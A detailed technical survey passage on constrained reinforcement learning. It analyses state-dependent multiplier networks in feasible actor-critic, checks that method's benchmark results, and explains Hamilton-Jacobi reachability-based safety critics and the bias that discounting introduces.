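The mix of states in the buffer also changes as the policy changes. By the scaling argument, this does not affect the solution as long as every constrained state keeps a positive share, but the multipliers may have to change. In the example with a single shared action, the multiplier of 400 on the outermost 1% of starts would have to rise to 800 if sampling cut the share of those states to 0.5%. If a state drops out of the buffer, training no longer maintains its multiplier. Zhang and colleagues argue that this erases penalties in states that are still hazardous, and they list it as one of two reasons why multiplier networks oscillate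 more than scalar multipliers.

Yu and colleagues also have a version that trains only on data from the current policy. This removes the old states, but the batch still contains every state along each run.

### Which multiplier weights a later action

The policy step has a second mismatch, which would remain even if the buffer held only data from the current policy. The cost term is the average of λ(s₀)V_c^π(s₀) over start states, and the mismatch appears when we compare the policy step with the exact gradient of this term, holding λ fixed.

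Let g_c(s) be the sum over actions of ∂π(a|s) Q_c(s, a), which is the effect on cost of changing the policy at s alone. Since V_c^π(s) is the sum over actions of π(a|s) Q_c(s, a), the product rule gives

∂V_c^π(s) = g_c(s) + γ times the average of ∂V_c^π(s′) over next states s′.

The last term has the same form as the left side, so substituting repeatedly along the run gives

∂V_c^π(s₀) = expected value of g_c(s₀) + γ g_c(s₁) + γ² g_c(s₂) + …

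Multiplying by λ(s₀) and averaging over starts gives the exact gradient:

expected value of λ(s₀) [ g_c(s₀) + γ g_c(s₁) + γ² g_c(s₂) + … ].

The multiplier of the starting state weights every action in the run, but the actor loss above weights each action by the multiplier of the state where the agent takes it. The action at s₂ therefore gets the weight λ(s₂).

Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, prove a general result that includes this formula as a special case. Their objective is a weighted sum of state values, in which a function called the interest sets how much each state matters. The gradient weights each state by its own interest plus the discounted weight of the states that lead into it. Replacing a state's own interest term with μ(s)λ(s) gives the formula above. They study rewards, not constraints, and do not use a multiplier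 as the interest.

Grouping the terms by state makes the comparison easier. Let ρ^π(s) be the state density from the previous section, ρ_B(s) the share of s in the buffer, and g_r(s) the counterpart of g_c(s) for reward. Let λ̄(s) be the average multiplier of the starts whose runs pass through s, counting each visit with its discount. Then

- the exact gradient is the sum over s of ρ^π(s) [ −g_r(s) + λ̄(s) g_c(s) ];
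- the gradient of the actor loss is the sum over s of ρ_B(s) [ −g_r(s) + λ(s) g_c(s) ].

In the corridor example, where runs met after leaving starting states with multipliers 1 and 5, λ̄ is 3. The actor loss uses whatever value the multiplier network outputs for the corridor itself.

The convergence proof of Yu and colleagues does not account for this difference. It treats each sampled actor gradient as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a Lagrangian averaged over initial states. Their appendix on the gaps between theory and practice covers continuous state spaces, neural networks, step sizes and exploration, but not the state distribution or the weighting.

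### A two-step path

Every run starts at A, where the agent picks an action u, and then moves to B, where it picks w and the run ends. The rewards are −(u − 3)² and −(w − 3)², the costs are u and w, and there is no discounting. The total cost from A may be at most 4.

The best policy is u = w = 2. With the exact gradient, λ(A) weights both actions, so each equals 3 − λ(A)/2, and dual ascent converges to λ(A) = 2.

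The actor loss gives u = 3 − λ(A)/2 and w = 3 − λ(B)/2. The buffer contains B, so B has its own multiplier, trained on the constraint w ≤ 4. Because w is never more than 3, the constraint is slack and λ(B) falls to zero. The agent then takes w = 3, which leaves an allowance of 1 at A, and λ(A) rises to 4 to bring u down to 1.

| Policy update | u | w | λ(A) | λ(B) | Total cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
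| Exact gradient, starts only | 2 | 2 | 2 | none | 4 | −2 |
| Exact gradient, A and B sampled equally | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 4 | −2.22 |
| Actor loss | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The middle row uses the exact gradient of the Lagrangian averaged over the buffer. That objective counts the reward at B twice, once in the value of A and once in the value of B, so optimizing it moves some of the allowance from A to B.

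All three policies meet the limit, and in the last row the multipliers satisfy complementary slackness at both states. Checking the constraints and multipliers would therefore reveal no problem, even though that policy gives up reward. The actor loss is wrong because the cost at B counts against the limit at A, and λ(B) does not reflect this.

It is unclear how much this matters in a full-size task. Ma and colleagues used a positive limit in their navigation tasks, so the mismatch can occur there, but they compared their algorithm only with three methods that constrain the average cost, which cannot isolate the effect of the weighting.

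### When the weightings agree

Using ρ_B in place of ρ^π may do little harm. Graves and colleagues show that if the policy is flexible enough to make the bracket zero at every state, the weights on the brackets do not affect the solution. This helps explain why standard algorithms that train on a buffer work well for maximizing reward, although they leave out part of the gradient. The weights do matter when different states give the policy the same input, and Graves and colleagues prove that these algorithms converge to the wrong policy in a three-state example.

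Their result does not cover the exchange of λ̄ for λ, because the multiplier is inside the bracket and changes where it equals zero. The policy in the two-step example is as flexible as possible, with a separate action for each state, and still ends up in the wrong place. The two brackets agree at a state only if λ(s) = λ̄(s) or g_c(s) = 0. This holds in several cases:

- The multiplier is constant, as with a scalar multiplier.
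- The multiplier varies between runs but stays the same along each run, and runs with different multipliers never meet.
- Every run lasts one step, as in the one-step example.
- Actions after the first step do not affect cost.

Different weightings can still lead to the same policy if the constraint is the all-steps condition. Suppose the two-step problem requires each action to be at most 2, instead of limiting the total to 4. The best policy is again u = w = 2. Training with the actor loss now produces this policy, because B has its own constraint w ≤ 2 and the multiplier at B rises to 2. In general, a path from A is safe exactly when A is acceptable and the rest of the path is safe, so the best safe way to continue from B does not depend on how the agent got there. With a positive limit on total cost, the best action at B depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred.

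This makes the mismatch less worrying for Yu and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues, who require safety at every step, than for Ma and colleagues. It also makes sampling later states from the buffer useful under the all-steps condition. If the multiplier update used only start states, λ(B) would not be trained, and the actor loss would weight the action at B by an arbitrary number.

With a positive cost limit, one remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state, as described in the first section. In the two-step problem, the state at B then includes the remaining budget, 4 − u, the value of A accounts for the effect of u on that budget, and the best choice is again u = w = 2.

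Another remedy is to keep the cumulative limit and use the exact weights. The algorithm would store the starting state with each transition and weight the cost gradient by λ(s₀) and the reward gradient by 1. With data from an old policy, it would also have to correct for how likely the current policy is to produce the same run. Graves and colleagues do this by multiplying probability ratios along the run, but they warn that these products can make the estimates very noisy and that the ratios become outdated as the policy changes. In their tests, a version that learned the weights directly did at least as well as the standard algorithm that leaves out part of the gradient.

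## Feasible actor-critic and its first results

The actor loss and multiplier update in the previous section come from feasible actor-critic (FAC), the algorithm of Ma and colleagues. FAC adds two networks to soft actor-critic, a general-purpose method that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. One network predicts cost, and the other outputs multipliers.

### The networks and their losses

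Soft actor-critic trains a policy network, the actor, alongside critic networks that estimate Q(s, a). Its objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by a temperature α, so that the agent keeps trying new actions.

FAC leaves the reward side of this method unchanged. Two critics estimate Q, and training uses the lower estimate, because a policy that searches for high values tends to find actions that a single critic overrates. Each critic moves towards a target made from the observed reward and the estimate at the next state:

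y = r + γ [ the lower Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ],

where a′ is an action that the current policy picks in s′.

The cost critic learns in the same way, without the randomness term. Its loss is

½ (Q_c(s, a) − [c + γ_c Q_c(s′, a′)])²,

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. If an action has just caused a cost of 1 and the estimate at the next state is 8, the target at γ_c = 0.99 is 8.92. The next-state estimates in all these targets come from slow copies of the critics, which move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update. The targets therefore change gradually.

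Ma and colleagues train only one cost critic, which may be a weakness. Training pushes the policy toward actions with low Q_c, so the policy tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and no second estimate corrects the error.

With the randomness term that the previous section left out, the policy loss for a state s from the buffer and an action a from the current policy is

α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s) (Q_c(s, a) − d).

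The threshold d has no effect on this step because it is the same for every action. Ignoring randomness, the policy update favors the action with the highest Q − λ(s)Q_c. Suppose a fast action has Q = 20 and Q_c = 14, and a slow one has Q = 17 and Q_c = 8. At λ(s) = 0.5, both score 13. At any higher multiplier, the slow action scores higher.

The multiplier network does gradient ascent on the last term, λ(s)(Q_c(s, a) − d), with the critic held fixed. With d = 10, the gradient with respect to λ(s) is 4 for the fast action, which raises λ(s), and −2 for the slow action, which lowers it. This is the dual ascent of the one-step example, applied to the network's parameters. The network's output must not be negative, so the version of FAC in *SafeRL-Kit* uses the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is positive for every x.

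The temperature α is also a Lagrange multiplier. Soft actor-critic sets a target for the policy's average randomness, raises α when the policy falls below the target, and lowers α when the policy exceeds it. FAC therefore trains a scalar multiplier for the average constraint on randomness alongside a multiplier function for cost.

### Order and pace of the updates

Training updates the three critics at every step. In the speed-limit tasks described below, it updates the policy every second step and the multiplier network every sixth. In the obstacle tasks, these intervals are four and twelve steps. The policy therefore gets three updates for each multiplier update, which gives it some time to adapt before the multipliers change again. Ma and colleagues took the idea of staggered updates from earlier work on adversarial training and on delayed policy updates.

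The learning rates partly offset this schedule. During training, the policy's rate falls from 0.00003 to 0.000001 and the multiplier network's from 0.00005 to 0.000005. Divided by three to account for its rarer updates, the multiplier's rate is a little over half the policy's at the start and about 1.7 times the policy's at the end. This comparison is rough, but convergence proofs for this kind of training usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy throughout.

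Ma and colleagues also delay training the multiplier network until the cost values approach the limit. An untrained cost critic outputs values near zero, far below a limit of 10, so early updates would lower the multipliers at every state before the critic had learned anything about danger. They chose this delay over the feedback controller that Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) to damp the oscillation of a scalar multiplier.

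Ma and colleagues say these measures significantly improve stability, but they report no runs without them. They also list oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates among FAC's remaining problems.

### From a danger rate to a cost limit

In the obstacle tasks each dangerous action costs 1, and the limit d = 10 stands for a danger rate of 10%, as the first section explained. For an episode of N steps with evenly spread danger, the exact conversion is

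d = 0.1 (1 − γ_c^N) / (1 − γ_c).

At γ_c = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the factor 1 − γ_c^N is 0.99996, so Ma and colleagues drop it.

When dangerous steps are not spread evenly through an episode, the two limits can give very different results. An episode with 100 dangerous steps out of 1,000 meets the 10% limit exactly, but if those steps come first, its discounted cost is about 63. If only the last 600 steps are dangerous, the discounted cost from the start is about 1.8.

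The replay buffer helps here. As the previous section explained, training imposes the limit at every state in the buffer and not only at starting states. If every state that the agent visits has a cost value of at most d, the danger rate is under control whatever the timing. The expected cost of step t is the expected value of V_c(s_t) − γ_c V_c(s_{t+1}). Over an episode these terms add up to at most

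d + (N − 1)(1 − γ_c) d,

which is 10 + 99.9, or about 110 dangerous steps in 1,000. The expected rate is then at most 11%, close to the 10% that the designers wanted. A limit on starting states alone gives no such bound.

### Earlier multiplier networks

Ma and colleagues call FAC the first model-free constrained reinforcement learning method to consider safety at each state. A model-free method learns from experience without a model of how the environment works.

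An earlier method for state constraints does not conflict with that claim, because it has no multiplier network and none of its multipliers is a function of the state. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem with state constraints*, trained a neural network policy to keep a simulated vehicle within state limits over a number of predicted steps. Their method needs known dynamics, and at each policy update it approximates the constraints by linear functions and solves a small dual problem. That problem has one multiplier per constraint and one more for a cap on the size of the update.

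A second paper is harder to reconcile with it. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, replaced the scalar multiplier with a neural network λ(s) more than two years before FAC, also without a model. They minimised a cost such as energy use and required the reward value to stay above a bound at each state the policy visits. This reverses the roles of reward and cost, but they point out that the theory applies equally to limits on cost. They argued for using a network because nearby states should have similar multipliers, just as they have similar values. One network outputs the multiplier and both critics' estimates.

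Bohez and colleagues also saw that some states cannot meet a fixed bound. For example, when a pendulum starts at the bottom and has to swing up, no policy earns the required reward during the swing. They suggested letting the bound vary with the state. Ma and colleagues instead exempt infeasible states from the constraint and identify them by the size of the multiplier, which a later section examines. They also applied the multiplier network to safety limits, while Bohez and colleagues mainly wanted smooth, economical movement. These two steps are FAC's contributions, as the multiplier network already existed.

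### Walking under a speed limit

Ma and colleagues tested FAC on two groups of simulated tasks, with five random seeds per method. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so the spread across seeds shows how much the results depend on chance.

The first group uses three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which run and walk in a vertical plane, and the four-legged Ant. The robots earn reward for walking under a speed limit of 1.5. The baselines are TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a 2017 method that computes each policy update to approximately satisfy the average constraint. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five seeds at the end of training.

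| Robot | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 1318 ± 26 | 1303 ± 120 | 967 ± 56 | 1180 ± 432 |
| HalfCheetah | Speed | 1.46 ± 0.01 | 1.41 ± 0.01 | 1.43 ± 0.13 | 1.63 ± 0.07 |
| Walker2d | Return | 1651 ± 314 | 979 ± 400 | 1483 ± 384 | 460 ± 69 |
| Walker2d | Speed | 1.30 ± 0.23 | 1.32 ± 0.05 | 1.67 ± 0.20 | 1.50 ± 0.09 |
| Ant | Return | 2121 ± 68 | 1898 ± 111 | 2017 ± 119 | 1646 ± 117 |
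| Ant | Speed | 1.48 ± 0.05 | 1.44 ± 0.05 | 1.52 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.03 |

FAC has the highest mean return on all three robots and keeps the mean speed under the limit on each. On HalfCheetah it leads CPO by 15 points, but CPO's results vary by 120 points between seeds, so the two are effectively tied. On Walker2d and Ant, FAC is clearly ahead of CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian comes closer to FAC on those two robots, but its mean speed exceeds the limit on both.

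These results give little evidence about whether the method enforces a pointwise constraint. The table reports average speed, the kind of quantity an average constraint limits, and a robot that alternates between fast and slow phases can keep its average under the limit while exceeding it in the fast phases. Ma and colleagues also designed these tasks to confirm Theorem 9, the claim about rewards that the one-step example contradicts. A robot can presumably obey a speed limit from any start by moving slowly, so every start is feasible, and the higher returns must have a source other than the pointwise constraint.

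The most likely one is soft actor-critic. Haarnoja and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that it matched or beat PPO on unconstrained MuJoCo robot tasks.

### Avoiding obstacles in Safety Gym

The second group comes from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of safe-exploration tasks. In Point-Button, a simple robot presses buttons, and in Car-Goal, a wheeled robot drives to goal positions. Both must avoid obstacles, some of which move. The limit was the 10% danger rate.

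Ma and colleagues reported the return and the danger rate at the end of training. They also ran 100 test episodes with the final networks and counted an episode as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were dangerous.

| Task | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Return | 17.08 ± 3.55 | 25.67 ± 1.96 | 18.76 ± 1.42 | 20.48 ± 0.63 |
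| Point-Button | Danger rate (%) | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 13.2 ± 0.7 | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 11.1 ± 0.9 |
| Point-Button | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Return | 7.51 ± 0.56 | 18.62 ± 3.25 | 12.49 ± 1.31 | 10.99 ± 2.25 |
| Car-Goal | Danger rate (%) | 6.1 ± 2.5 | 16.7 ± 1.9 | 12.3 ± 1.6 | 9.8 ± 1.1 |
| Car-Goal | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |

The difference in dangerous episodes is far too large to be sampling error within 100 tests. But Ma and colleagues give one count per method with no spread across seeds, although TRPO-Lagrangian's danger rate in Point-Button had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between training runs.

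An episode that is not counted as dangerous can still contain dangerous actions. At FAC's average rate of about 6%, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about 60 of them, which is within what the designers allowed.

FAC earned less reward than every baseline in both tasks. In Point-Button its return was 9% below that of TRPO-Lagrangian, a gap within the variation between seeds, and 33% below that of CPO. In Car-Goal it was 32% below PPO-Lagrangian, 40% below TRPO-Lagrangian and 60% below CPO. Ma and colleagues consider this loss of reward reasonable. The comparison with CPO isn't quite fair, because CPO had danger rates of 13% and 17%. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian in Car-Goal is more informative, because PPO-Lagrangian met the average limit, with a danger rate of 9.8%, and still earned almost 50% more than FAC.

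Ma and colleagues write that TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian satisfied their average constraint, but in the table only PPO-Lagrangian in Car-Goal had a mean rate below 10%. The other three means were between 10.5% and 12.3%.

### Lower danger or more even danger

If the rates are spread symmetrically around the mean, a method that meets an average limit exactly will exceed it in roughly half of its episodes. The baselines' counts of 47 and 52 are therefore to be expected even when the methods work as designed. FAC's average was almost four points below the limit, and that margin alone removes many dangerous episodes.

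A rough calculation suggests how many dangerous episodes would remain if only the average fell. In Point-Button, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 11.1%, and 66 of its 100 episodes exceeded 10%. If the episode rates follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Shifting that curve to FAC's average of 6.4% leaves about 8 episodes in 100 above 10%, compared with FAC's 3. The estimate combines an average from training with a count from testing, and sampling error in the 66 could put it anywhere between about 3 and 17. Even so, most of the drop from 66 to 3 could come from the lower average, without any change in how evenly the danger is spread.

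The lower average may result from the pointwise constraint. If no state may exceed 10% and only the hardest ones reach it, the average must be below 10%. The lower average may equally be a side effect of training, for example if rising multipliers at infeasible states in the buffer also raise the multipliers at neighbouring states and make the agent too cautious there. Ma and colleagues ran every method at the same limit. Running the scalar methods at a limit of 6% as well would have helped to separate these explanations, by showing how many episodes still exceeded 10% and how much reward the methods earned.

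Ma and colleagues come closest to checking the constraint state by state when they compare cost values for batches of states from Point-Button training, as described in the first section. Under FAC, most of these states had cost values below the limit, while under CPO even more of them exceeded it than under TRPO-Lagrangian. But the cost values come from the learned networks, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that value estimates in reinforcement learning are rarely accurate. A direct test would start many runs from the same state, average their actual costs, and repeat this for many starting states.

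### What else differed from the baselines

All three baselines are on-policy, meaning they collect a batch of data with the current policy and discard it after use, while FAC reuses old transitions from its replay buffer. The learning curves are plotted against training iterations, but an iteration uses 2,048 transitions in CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian and 256 in FAC, drawn from the buffer, so the curves cannot show which method needs less experience. FAC also has the randomness bonus, the paired reward critics, the staggered updates and the delayed start of the multiplier, any of which could change both reward and safety.

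The 2021 results do not include a run that isolates the effect of the multiplier network. Such a run would keep the rest of FAC unchanged and replace λ(s) with a single λ, updated from the average of Q_c(s, a) − d over the same batches. *SafeRL-Kit* includes both FAC and an off-policy method with a scalar multiplier, and a later section reports how they compared.

Bohez and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2019. They trained Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, to move over rough terrain at 0.5 m/s or faster using as little power as possible. They used the same base algorithm with a scalar multiplier and with a state-dependent one. With the scalar multiplier, the robot alternated during training between moving too slowly at low power and too fast at high power before it settled. With the state-dependent multiplier, it stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less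 power, and the multipliers were generally smaller.

The network therefore made training steadier in this task, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that plain dual ascent oscillates. Bohez and colleagues used two safeguards that FAC's losses lack: they capped the multiplier, and they divided each state's objective by 1 + λ(s) so that a state with a large multiplier could not dominate the policy update. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* uses the same division for a scalar multiplier. The task was also easier in one respect, because a robot that can walk at 0.5 m/s can meet the speed requirement from nearly every state it visits. In Point-Button, a moving obstacle can leave the agent in a state where no action is safe enough, and the multiplier there keeps rising.

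## Constraining the worst future violation

Feasible actor-critic limits a sum of future costs, so an agent can meet its 10% limit and still spend dozens of steps per episode in danger. In 2022, Yu and colleagues kept the multiplier network but applied the multiplier to the worst violation on the future path instead of the sum. Limiting the worst violation also limits the violation at every other step. Their method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, takes this quantity from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for computing the states from which a system can stay safe.

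### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The method needs a model ds/dt = f(s, a, d), which gives the rate of change of the state s under an action a and a disturbance d, such as wind. As before, h is positive exactly in the unacceptable states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) defines the value V(s, t) as the largest h on the path from state s at time t to a horizon T, when the actions keep it as low as possible and the disturbance pushes it as high as possible. If V(s, t) is positive, no choice of actions can rule out a failure before T.

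The value solves a differential equation:

max{ h(s) − V, ∂V/∂t + min over a, max over d of ∇V · f(s, a, d) } = 0.

Neither term is positive, and at least one is always zero. If the worst moment is still ahead, V is constant along the best path, so the second term is zero. If the worst moment is now, V equals h(s), so the first term is zero. Over an infinite horizon, V does not depend on t, so ∂V/∂t is zero.

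The braking car from the first section gives a value that is easy to check. It has a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², h = −x, and no disturbance. Under full braking the car stops with x − v²/10 metres to spare, so

V(x, v) = v²/10 − x.

With deceleration a, the distance x shrinks at rate v and the speed v falls at rate a, so V changes at rate v − va/5. The lowest possible rate is zero, at a = 5. The other term, h − V, is −v²/10, which is never positive, so the equation holds. V is the same function as the valid barrier function B in the first section, so it equals −10 at 20 m/s with 50 m left.

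Standard solvers compute V on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a problem with six variables needs a trillion grid points. Ganai and colleagues report that practical uses of this approach have not gone beyond six dimensions. Yu and colleagues' largest task has 112 dimensions.

### Learning the value from experience

Jaime Fisac and colleagues connected this theory to reinforcement learning in 2019. In discrete time, with s′ as the next state, the best achievable value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

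V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V_h*(s′) }.

Its solution identifies the feasible region as the states with V_h*(s) ≤ 0, but the policy that goes with it always takes the safest action, such as full braking. Yu and colleagues wanted one policy that also earns reward, so they needed the value of an arbitrary policy π in a deterministic environment:

V_h^π(s) = the maximum of h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … along the path of π from s₀ = s.

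This is the reachability value function, which they call the safety value function. It satisfies a self-consistency condition,

V_h^π(s) = max{ h(s), V_h^π(s′) },

because the largest number in a list is either the first one or the largest of the rest. The driver who brakes at only 2.5 m/s² has V_h^π = v²/5 − x. At 20 m/s with 50 m left, this is +30, while the best achievable value is −10. The state is feasible, but this driver crashes.

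Neither equation works as a learning rule. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever, with h = −1. The true value is −1, but V = max{−1, V} holds for every V from −1 upwards. A critic that starts at 0.5 would stay there. An ordinary value function avoids this because its update is a contraction: each round multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor or less. Fisac and colleagues obtained the same property with a discounted equation:

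V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) }.

For the agent that stays put, this becomes V = −(1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is V = −1. One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after the current step. With probability 1 − γ the run ends, and only the current h counts.

### How discounting moves the boundary

Discounting also changes the sign of some values. Suppose h is −1 at every step until a lasting violation of 0.1 begins. The value at the violation is 0.1. One step earlier it is −(1 − γ) + 0.1γ, and n steps earlier it is

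1.1 × γⁿ − 1.

At γ = 0.99, this value is +0.005 nine steps before the violation and −0.005 ten steps before it. A state ten or more steps before the violation therefore looks safe, even though this policy is certain to fail from there. The table gives the distance at which this first happens for other settings, all with h = −1 until the violation.

| γ | Violation of 0.1 | Violation of 1 |
|---|---|---|
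| 0.9 | 1 step before | 7 steps before |
| 0.99 | 10 steps before | 69 steps before |
| 0.999 | 96 steps before | 693 steps before |

The error is always in this direction. If V is the true value, then h(s) ≤ V(s), so (1 − γ)h(s) + γV(s) ≤ V(s). Repeated updates that start from the true value therefore never raise it. As a result, the region that a discounted critic classifies as safe contains every safe state but can also include unsafe ones.

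When the car is travelling at 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, the discounted value under full braking is about 35 − x, but the car needs 40 m to stop. This calculation lets the car pass through the obstacle, so h keeps rising until the car stops. A car with 36 m left has a value of about −1 but still crashes. At γ = 0.999, the boundary is only about half a metre too close. The boundary also depends on the step length, because γ applies once per step. With steps of 0.01 seconds and γ = 0.99, it moves to about 15 m.

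Yu and colleagues add the discount so that their convergence proof works, and they train the off-policy version of their algorithm with γ = 0.99. They prove that the discounted update has a unique solution, but then treat this solution as the undiscounted value, which it equals only in the limit γ → 1. Their on-policy version avoids the problem by fitting the safety critic to the largest h observed in the rest of the episode.

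The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still uses the discounted equation and relies on the same limit. But the update is a contraction because γ is below 1, so raising γ makes the value more accurate but training less stable. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy from stability. Its target takes the largest h over the next n observed steps and, with probability δⁿ, combines it with the current estimate at the end of those steps. The number n is random, with an average of 1/(1 − p), where p is the λ of the title, not a Lagrange multiplier. The update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and its solution approaches the undiscounted value as p approaches 1. In the example with a violation of 0.1, setting both p and δ to 0.99 means the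 state first looks safe 50 steps before the violation instead of 10.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated humanoid robots that had to keep their balance or avoid thrown balls. Among states that later led to a violation, 49% to 60% had a value at or below zero with the discounted one-step target, compared with 0.2% to 6.5% with the multi-step target. On a real robot, the error rates were 45% and 72% with the one-step target and 20% and 31% with the multi-step target.

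These figures do not show how much of the failure comes from discounting. One-step targets also propagate information about a violation back only one step at a time, and Chen and colleagues trained for only 2,000 gradient steps. They include a run with p = 0, which fails almost exactly as badly, and describe it as the one-step target with γ = 1. But its average target is (1 − δ)h(s) + δ max{h(s), V(s′)}, which is the discounted equation with δ in place of γ. If the run kept the default δ = 0.99, it had the same discount as the baseline at the end of training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of discounting from that of slow propagation.

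El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead discount h itself. They derive their equation for reaching a target and note that avoidance is analogous. For avoidance, the value is the largest γᵗh(s_t) on the path, which satisfies V(s) = max{h(s), γV(s′)}. Discounting does not change the sign of h, so the value is positive exactly when the path contains a violation. Ten steps before the violation of 0.1, it is 0.09.

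This solution has a drawback for multiplier methods. On a path that stays safe forever, γᵗh(s_t) approaches zero from below, so over an infinite horizon every safe state has a value of exactly zero. The boundary is still correct, but safe states no longer have the negative margin that a multiplier needs in order to fall. A similar limitation applies to the discounted value in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which assigns βᵏ when the agent first reaches a known safe set after k steps without a violation. Discounting doesn't change which states have a positive value, but the value can never be negative.

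A correct equation no longer guarantees safety once a neural network approximates its solution. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* that a policy may fail even when its learned value is negative, which should indicate safety. They therefore check the planned path online by solving a convex optimisation problem at each step.

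### The constrained problem and the algorithm

Yu and colleagues give feasible and infeasible starting states different objectives. Their problem is to maximise the average over starting states s of

- V^π(s), if s is feasible;
- −V_h^π(s), if s is infeasible,

subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 at every feasible starting state. From an infeasible state some violation is certain, so the policy only tries to keep the worst one small.

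The algorithm does not know which states are feasible. Yu and colleagues therefore use a surrogate Lagrangian that treats all starting states alike:

the average over s of [ −V^π(s) + λ(s) V_h^π(s) ], with 0 ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ_max.

At an infeasible state, V_h^π(s) is positive under every policy, so λ(s) rises until it reaches the cap λ_max. The policy then minimises V_h^π(s) − V^π(s)/λ_max there, and the reward term shrinks as the cap grows. An earlier section described the proof that the surrogate solves the original problem in the limit.

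With a finite cap on the multiplier, a higher return can still outweigh a larger violation. Suppose that from an infeasible state one policy has a worst violation of 0.5 and a return of 100, and another has a worst violation of 0.4 and a return of 80. With λ_max = 100, their surrogate values are −50 and −40, so minimizing the surrogate selects the policy with the larger violation. The order reverses only when the cap exceeds 200, the difference in return divided by the difference in violation. Two later methods, RESPO and feasible policy iteration, build the separate objectives into the policy update.

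The algorithm differs from feasible actor-critic mainly in its safety critic. Q_h(s, a) estimates the worst h after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. At each training step it moves towards

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q_h(s′, π(s′))}.

Q_h replaces Q_c − d in the policy loss and the multiplier update, so λ(s) increases where Q_h is positive and decreases where it is negative.

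The designer no longer has to choose a cost threshold d, because the limit on Q_h is always zero. Yu and colleagues implement an off-policy version, reachable actor critic (RAC), on top of soft actor-critic, and an on-policy version, reachable constrained optimisation (RCO), on top of PPO.

### Comparing constraint functions

The choice of constraint function determines when a multiplier can fall again.

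| Constraint function | Value when the path stays safe | When the multiplier falls | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value with limit 0 | Exactly 0 | Never | Which states count as violations |
| Cost value with limit d > 0 | −d, after subtracting the limit | Whenever the discounted cost is below d, even if violations occur | The cost and d |
| Reachability value | Minus the smallest margin on the path | Wherever the path keeps a margin | h |
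| Barrier condition ḣ + μh ≤ 0 | Depends on the speed towards the boundary | Where the approach is slow enough | h and μ |

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes. Suppose an early policy crashes from some state and its multiplier rises to 3. A later policy passes the obstacle with 0.5 m to spare. Under a cost constraint with a limit of zero, the violation is zero and the multiplier stays at 3. Under a reachability constraint, the value is −0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update and reaches zero after 60 updates. The stuck multiplier would be harmless if cost estimates were exact, since a safe path has zero cost whatever the multiplier. But a learned critic mistakenly gives some safe actions a small positive cost, and a large multiplier magnifies the error.

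The reachability value also makes strict feasibility possible, which a cost limit of zero rules out, because a policy that stays clear of the obstacle has a strictly negative value. This holds only in the interior of the feasible region. A car at 20 m/s exactly 40 m from the obstacle can at best stop right at it, so its best value is zero. If the starting states cover the whole region and V_h* varies continuously, they include such boundary states, so no policy keeps a fixed positive margin at every starting state. The assumption that Yu and colleagues call strict feasibility requires only V_h^π ≤ 0.

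The maximum violation along a path does not reflect how many steps violate the constraint. Once a violation of 0.5 is unavoidable, a path with one such step and a path with a hundred have the same reachability value, so the constraint gives the policy no reason to leave the danger area quickly. A cost value sums the violations, so it is higher for the second path.

The method can also misjudge safety when transitions are random. Suppose h is −1 now, and the next state has a value of −1 with probability 0.9 and +1 with probability 0.1. The critic's target averages these to about −0.8, which counts as safe despite a 10% chance of a violation. Yu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, and Ganai and colleagues list the method among those that handle neither noise nor disturbances.

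Constraints on a running total can be written in the same form. If h is the negative of the remaining budget defined in the first section, the reachability value is the largest budget overrun on the path.

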